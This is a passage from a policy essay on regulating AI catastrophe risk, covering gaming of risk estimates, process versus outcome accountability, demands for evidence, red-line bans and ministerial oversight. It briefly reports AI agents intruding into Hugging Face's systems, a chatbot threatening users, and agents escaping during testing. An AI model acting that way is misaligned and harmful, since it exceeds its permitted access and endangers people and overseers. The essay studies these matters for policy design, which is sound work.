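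4 × 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.95 in 10,000

and the developer now complies with a limit of 1 in 10,000. The analysts could defend each change, because the evidence for any one factor is thin. Jackson and colleagues warn that with data this poor, small changes in assumptions can produce large changes in the result even when everyone is honest.

A regulator could make analysts commit to a method before they see the result. The workshop participants mostly thought that analysts should update a risk model when the evidence changes, for instance after the release of a much more capable AI model, and not only on fixed dates. That is sensible, but it lets a developer choose which new evidence to act on, so the regulator would need to decide when an update is due.

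Whoever combines the estimates will also face pressure. Jackson and colleagues discuss a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which brings together results from many climate models. They note that governments with an interest in low estimates have been able to influence the IPCC, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. They expect AI developers to press for low estimates too.

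Inspectors can more easily prove that a developer skipped a required measure, provided someone recorded what the developer did. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report design faults by email, because an opposing lawyer could use the email in court. They would require developers to document their risk assessments and safeguards, and let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. They found that none of the seven jurisdictions they checked in February 2025, including the EU, China and the United States, allowed that comparison. Even with good records, a developer can game the rules by running every required test carelessly.

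An undisclosed change leaves the least room for dispute because it can be proved without knowing the true risk. Jackson and colleagues recommend a log of each assumption, the evidence for it, and the analysts' confidence in it. A developer could still hide an important change among hundreds of trivial ones, or describe a looser rule as a clarification. The law could prevent much of this by requiring developers to record in every entry how much the change moved the risk estimate.

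A gap between two estimates is much weaker evidence. Expert estimates of AI risk can differ a hundredfold, so a tenfold gap may be an honest disagreement. Such a gap could reasonably trigger a public explanation but not a penalty. The explanation would show which assumption the two teams disagree about.

A second team can also agree too readily with the first. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe mutual fund managers who stay close to the consensus because their employers can't fire all of them. Risk analysts would have the same reason to stay close to the official figure, so the second team should finish its estimate before seeing the first team's. Jackson and colleagues add that no organization should audit a developer it also sells services to, and suggest assigning evaluators at random.

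### Judging people by their methods or their results

Most of these findings concern what officials and developers did, not what happened as a result. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people must justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where they answer only for the result. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on both and asked when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Hall (2015) cites their review as evidence that accountability can reduce bias or make it worse.

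Early experiments mostly favored process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe studies in which it made people less likely to keep funding a failing project and made their probability judgements better calibrated. One explanation is that people judged on results become anxious and think rigidly, while people who know a defensible method will protect them can weigh the evidence.

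Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organizations. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know what their evaluators considered a good method, so they had to prepare for any objection. Officials usually know which procedures their superiors accept, and can follow them without much thought. Many experimenters also interviewed the people they judged on process but only paid bonuses to those they judged on results, so the first group may have improved partly because they were treated with respect.

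The benefit of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people made predictions from several clues. Process accountability improved their judgement when each clue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Estimating AI risk looks more like the second kind of task, because a model's skill at writing malicious software matters far more if its safeguards are weak.

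The largest test came from a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) followed 1,850 people who answered up to 137 questions over ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers trained the participants and randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on process, or on both. Half of the process score was based on habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half on how useful other trained forecasters found their reasoning.

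| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 is best, 2 is worst) | Share of views of a written explanation that led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The accuracy group did best, and its lead grew as the tournament went on, though the differences between individual forecasters were small. People judged on process wrote more persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts, the new forecasts were more accurate 85% of the time, but the gain was about the same whichever group wrote the explanation.

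The forecasters judged on accuracy received a new score about three times a month. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold with fewer chances to learn. Someone estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe would probably never receive a score, so judging them on results would lose its advantage. Regulators could score analysts on smaller events and inspect their methods for the rest, which would be closest to how the third group was judged.

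Tetlock and Mellers describe what can happen when people judge analysts by a few dramatic outcomes. Critics attacked US intelligence agencies for failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for reporting weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that did not exist. Unless such pressure makes analysts better at telling real threats from false ones, it only changes which mistakes they make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI reviewers block 77% of dangerous models and 23% of harmless ones. After a disaster they become more cautious and block 93% of the dangerous models and 50% of the harmless ones. They would look more effective, but they would only be more willing to block models, not better at telling which ones are dangerous.

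Results can also mislead because people act on forecasts. If a regulator blocks a dangerous model and nothing happens, the developer can claim that the warning was false, and nobody can run the year again to check. Tetlock and Mellers give the feared Y2K computer failures as a disputed example. They also describe how people game results, as when Heinz managers shifted the timing of shipments to earn bonuses for steady growth. A developer with a yearly limit on serious incidents could similarly delay classifying one until January.

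### Waiting for harm

Some policymakers want governments to act only on harm that has already occurred. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, in 2024, he argued that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Seventeen researchers made a more careful case that year, writing that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. The demand for evidence has force, because a government that may restrict anything on the basis of an imagined disaster has few limits on its power.

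Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, and the company never published a report explaining why. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before the one that killed its crew, so a rule that required observed harm would have given regulators no reason to act.

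Casper and colleagues also show that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco and helped its campaign against urgent action, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison with AI is imperfect because doctors already had data linking smoking to lung cancer when tobacco companies denied it, whereas nobody has data on an AI catastrophe. The tobacco history shows that calls for more evidence can be insincere, but not that AI is dangerous.

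Their strongest argument doesn't depend on that history. They distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, much as food law both bans ingredients and requires nutrition labels. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone the first kind of rule, but see it as a reason to adopt the second kind sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 duties of the second kind, including registering models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They answer the objection that these duties would burden developers by saying that leading companies have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones.

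On this reasoning, a government should make developers estimate the risk of catastrophe and disclose their assumptions now, before any harm has occurred. Whether an estimate above the limit should stop a release is a separate question, because stopping it would restrict what developers may do.

### Keeping the number or replacing it

The mildest use of a catastrophe target would require officials to estimate the risk and explain the estimate in public, with no penalty for a high figure. Supporters can point to the Governor's letter, which also carries no penalty but still makes the Bank answer for its decisions. The tournament gives them some support too, because people who had to explain their thinking helped others improve their forecasts. But readers found those explanations persuasive even though the group that wrote them was the least accurate. Members of parliament could also be persuaded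 by a well-written explanation of a bad estimate, and unlike the forecasters, they would never learn the right answer.

Officials could instead use the number only once, to derive a proxy target such as safeguards that stop 99% of attempts, and judge developers on that alone. Inspectors could then prove a miss. The danger is that officials choose the requirement first. If developers can manage only 98%, an official who cuts the assumed number of attacking groups from ten to five gets the same risk:

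10 × 1% = 5 × 2%

To prevent this, the government would have to publish its assumptions before anyone proposed a requirement, and an outside auditor would have to approve later changes.

Bans don't depend on probabilities. Jackson and colleagues trace "red lines" for AI to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban certain weapons instead of managing their risks. They describe the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines as calling for clear and verifiable thresholds for risks that everyone finds unacceptable. Such bans suit people who don't trust the developers. Tetlock and Mellers observe that people who distrust an organization prefer to judge it by its results, because they suspect it of faking its procedures.

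A ban on AI agents entering other people's computer systems without permission is appealing because an outsider can sometimes detect a violation and start a case, and no panel has to judge how close the incident came to a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents would have broken such a ban in July 2026 when they got into Hugging Face, which discovered the intrusion itself and could have started a case against OpenAI.

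Other red lines would be harder to police. To enforce a ban on models that give "meaningful uplift" to people making biological weapons, officials would need tests and a definition of "meaningful", which would reopen much of the argument over capability thresholds. Breaches can also stay hidden. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a large secret program for years.

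A strict ban can also be impossible to keep. If each of 10,000 test runs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an agent escape, the chance of at least one escape is 63%. A regulator would have to stop the testing or overlook breaches, and overlooking them would mean tolerating a level of risk that nobody had voted for. One proposal that Jackson and colleagues describe combines absolute bans on the worst events with probability estimates for everything else. This would at least limit the strictest rules to events that are rare and easy to recognize.

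The remaining option is to leave the decision to elected politicians, as Tucker would if outsiders can't monitor the objective. His rules also require that legislators understand the objective and that the public can broadly follow it. A minister would then decide, with published expert advice, whether each of the most capable models could go on sale. Voters might not know whether the minister was right, but they would know who made the decision and could vote the government out.

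Politicians have their own reasons to accept too much risk, because the benefits of a new model arrive before the next election and a catastrophe may not. Tucker makes a similar point about financial markets, where a boom can please voters and donors while it lasts. For that reason, Money and Banking finds the case for independence in financial regulation compelling, despite its complaint about the Federal Reserve's mandate there. Elections would rarely punish a reckless minister, because even at an annual risk of 1%, a four-year term has a 96% chance of passing without a catastrophe.

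Tucker's rules allow an arrangement in between, in which ministers can overrule an independent agency if the law explicitly permits it and requires them to tell parliament and the public each time. An AI regulator could then refuse a release because the estimated risk was above the limit, and a minister who wanted to allow it would have to sign a public order accepting the higher risk.
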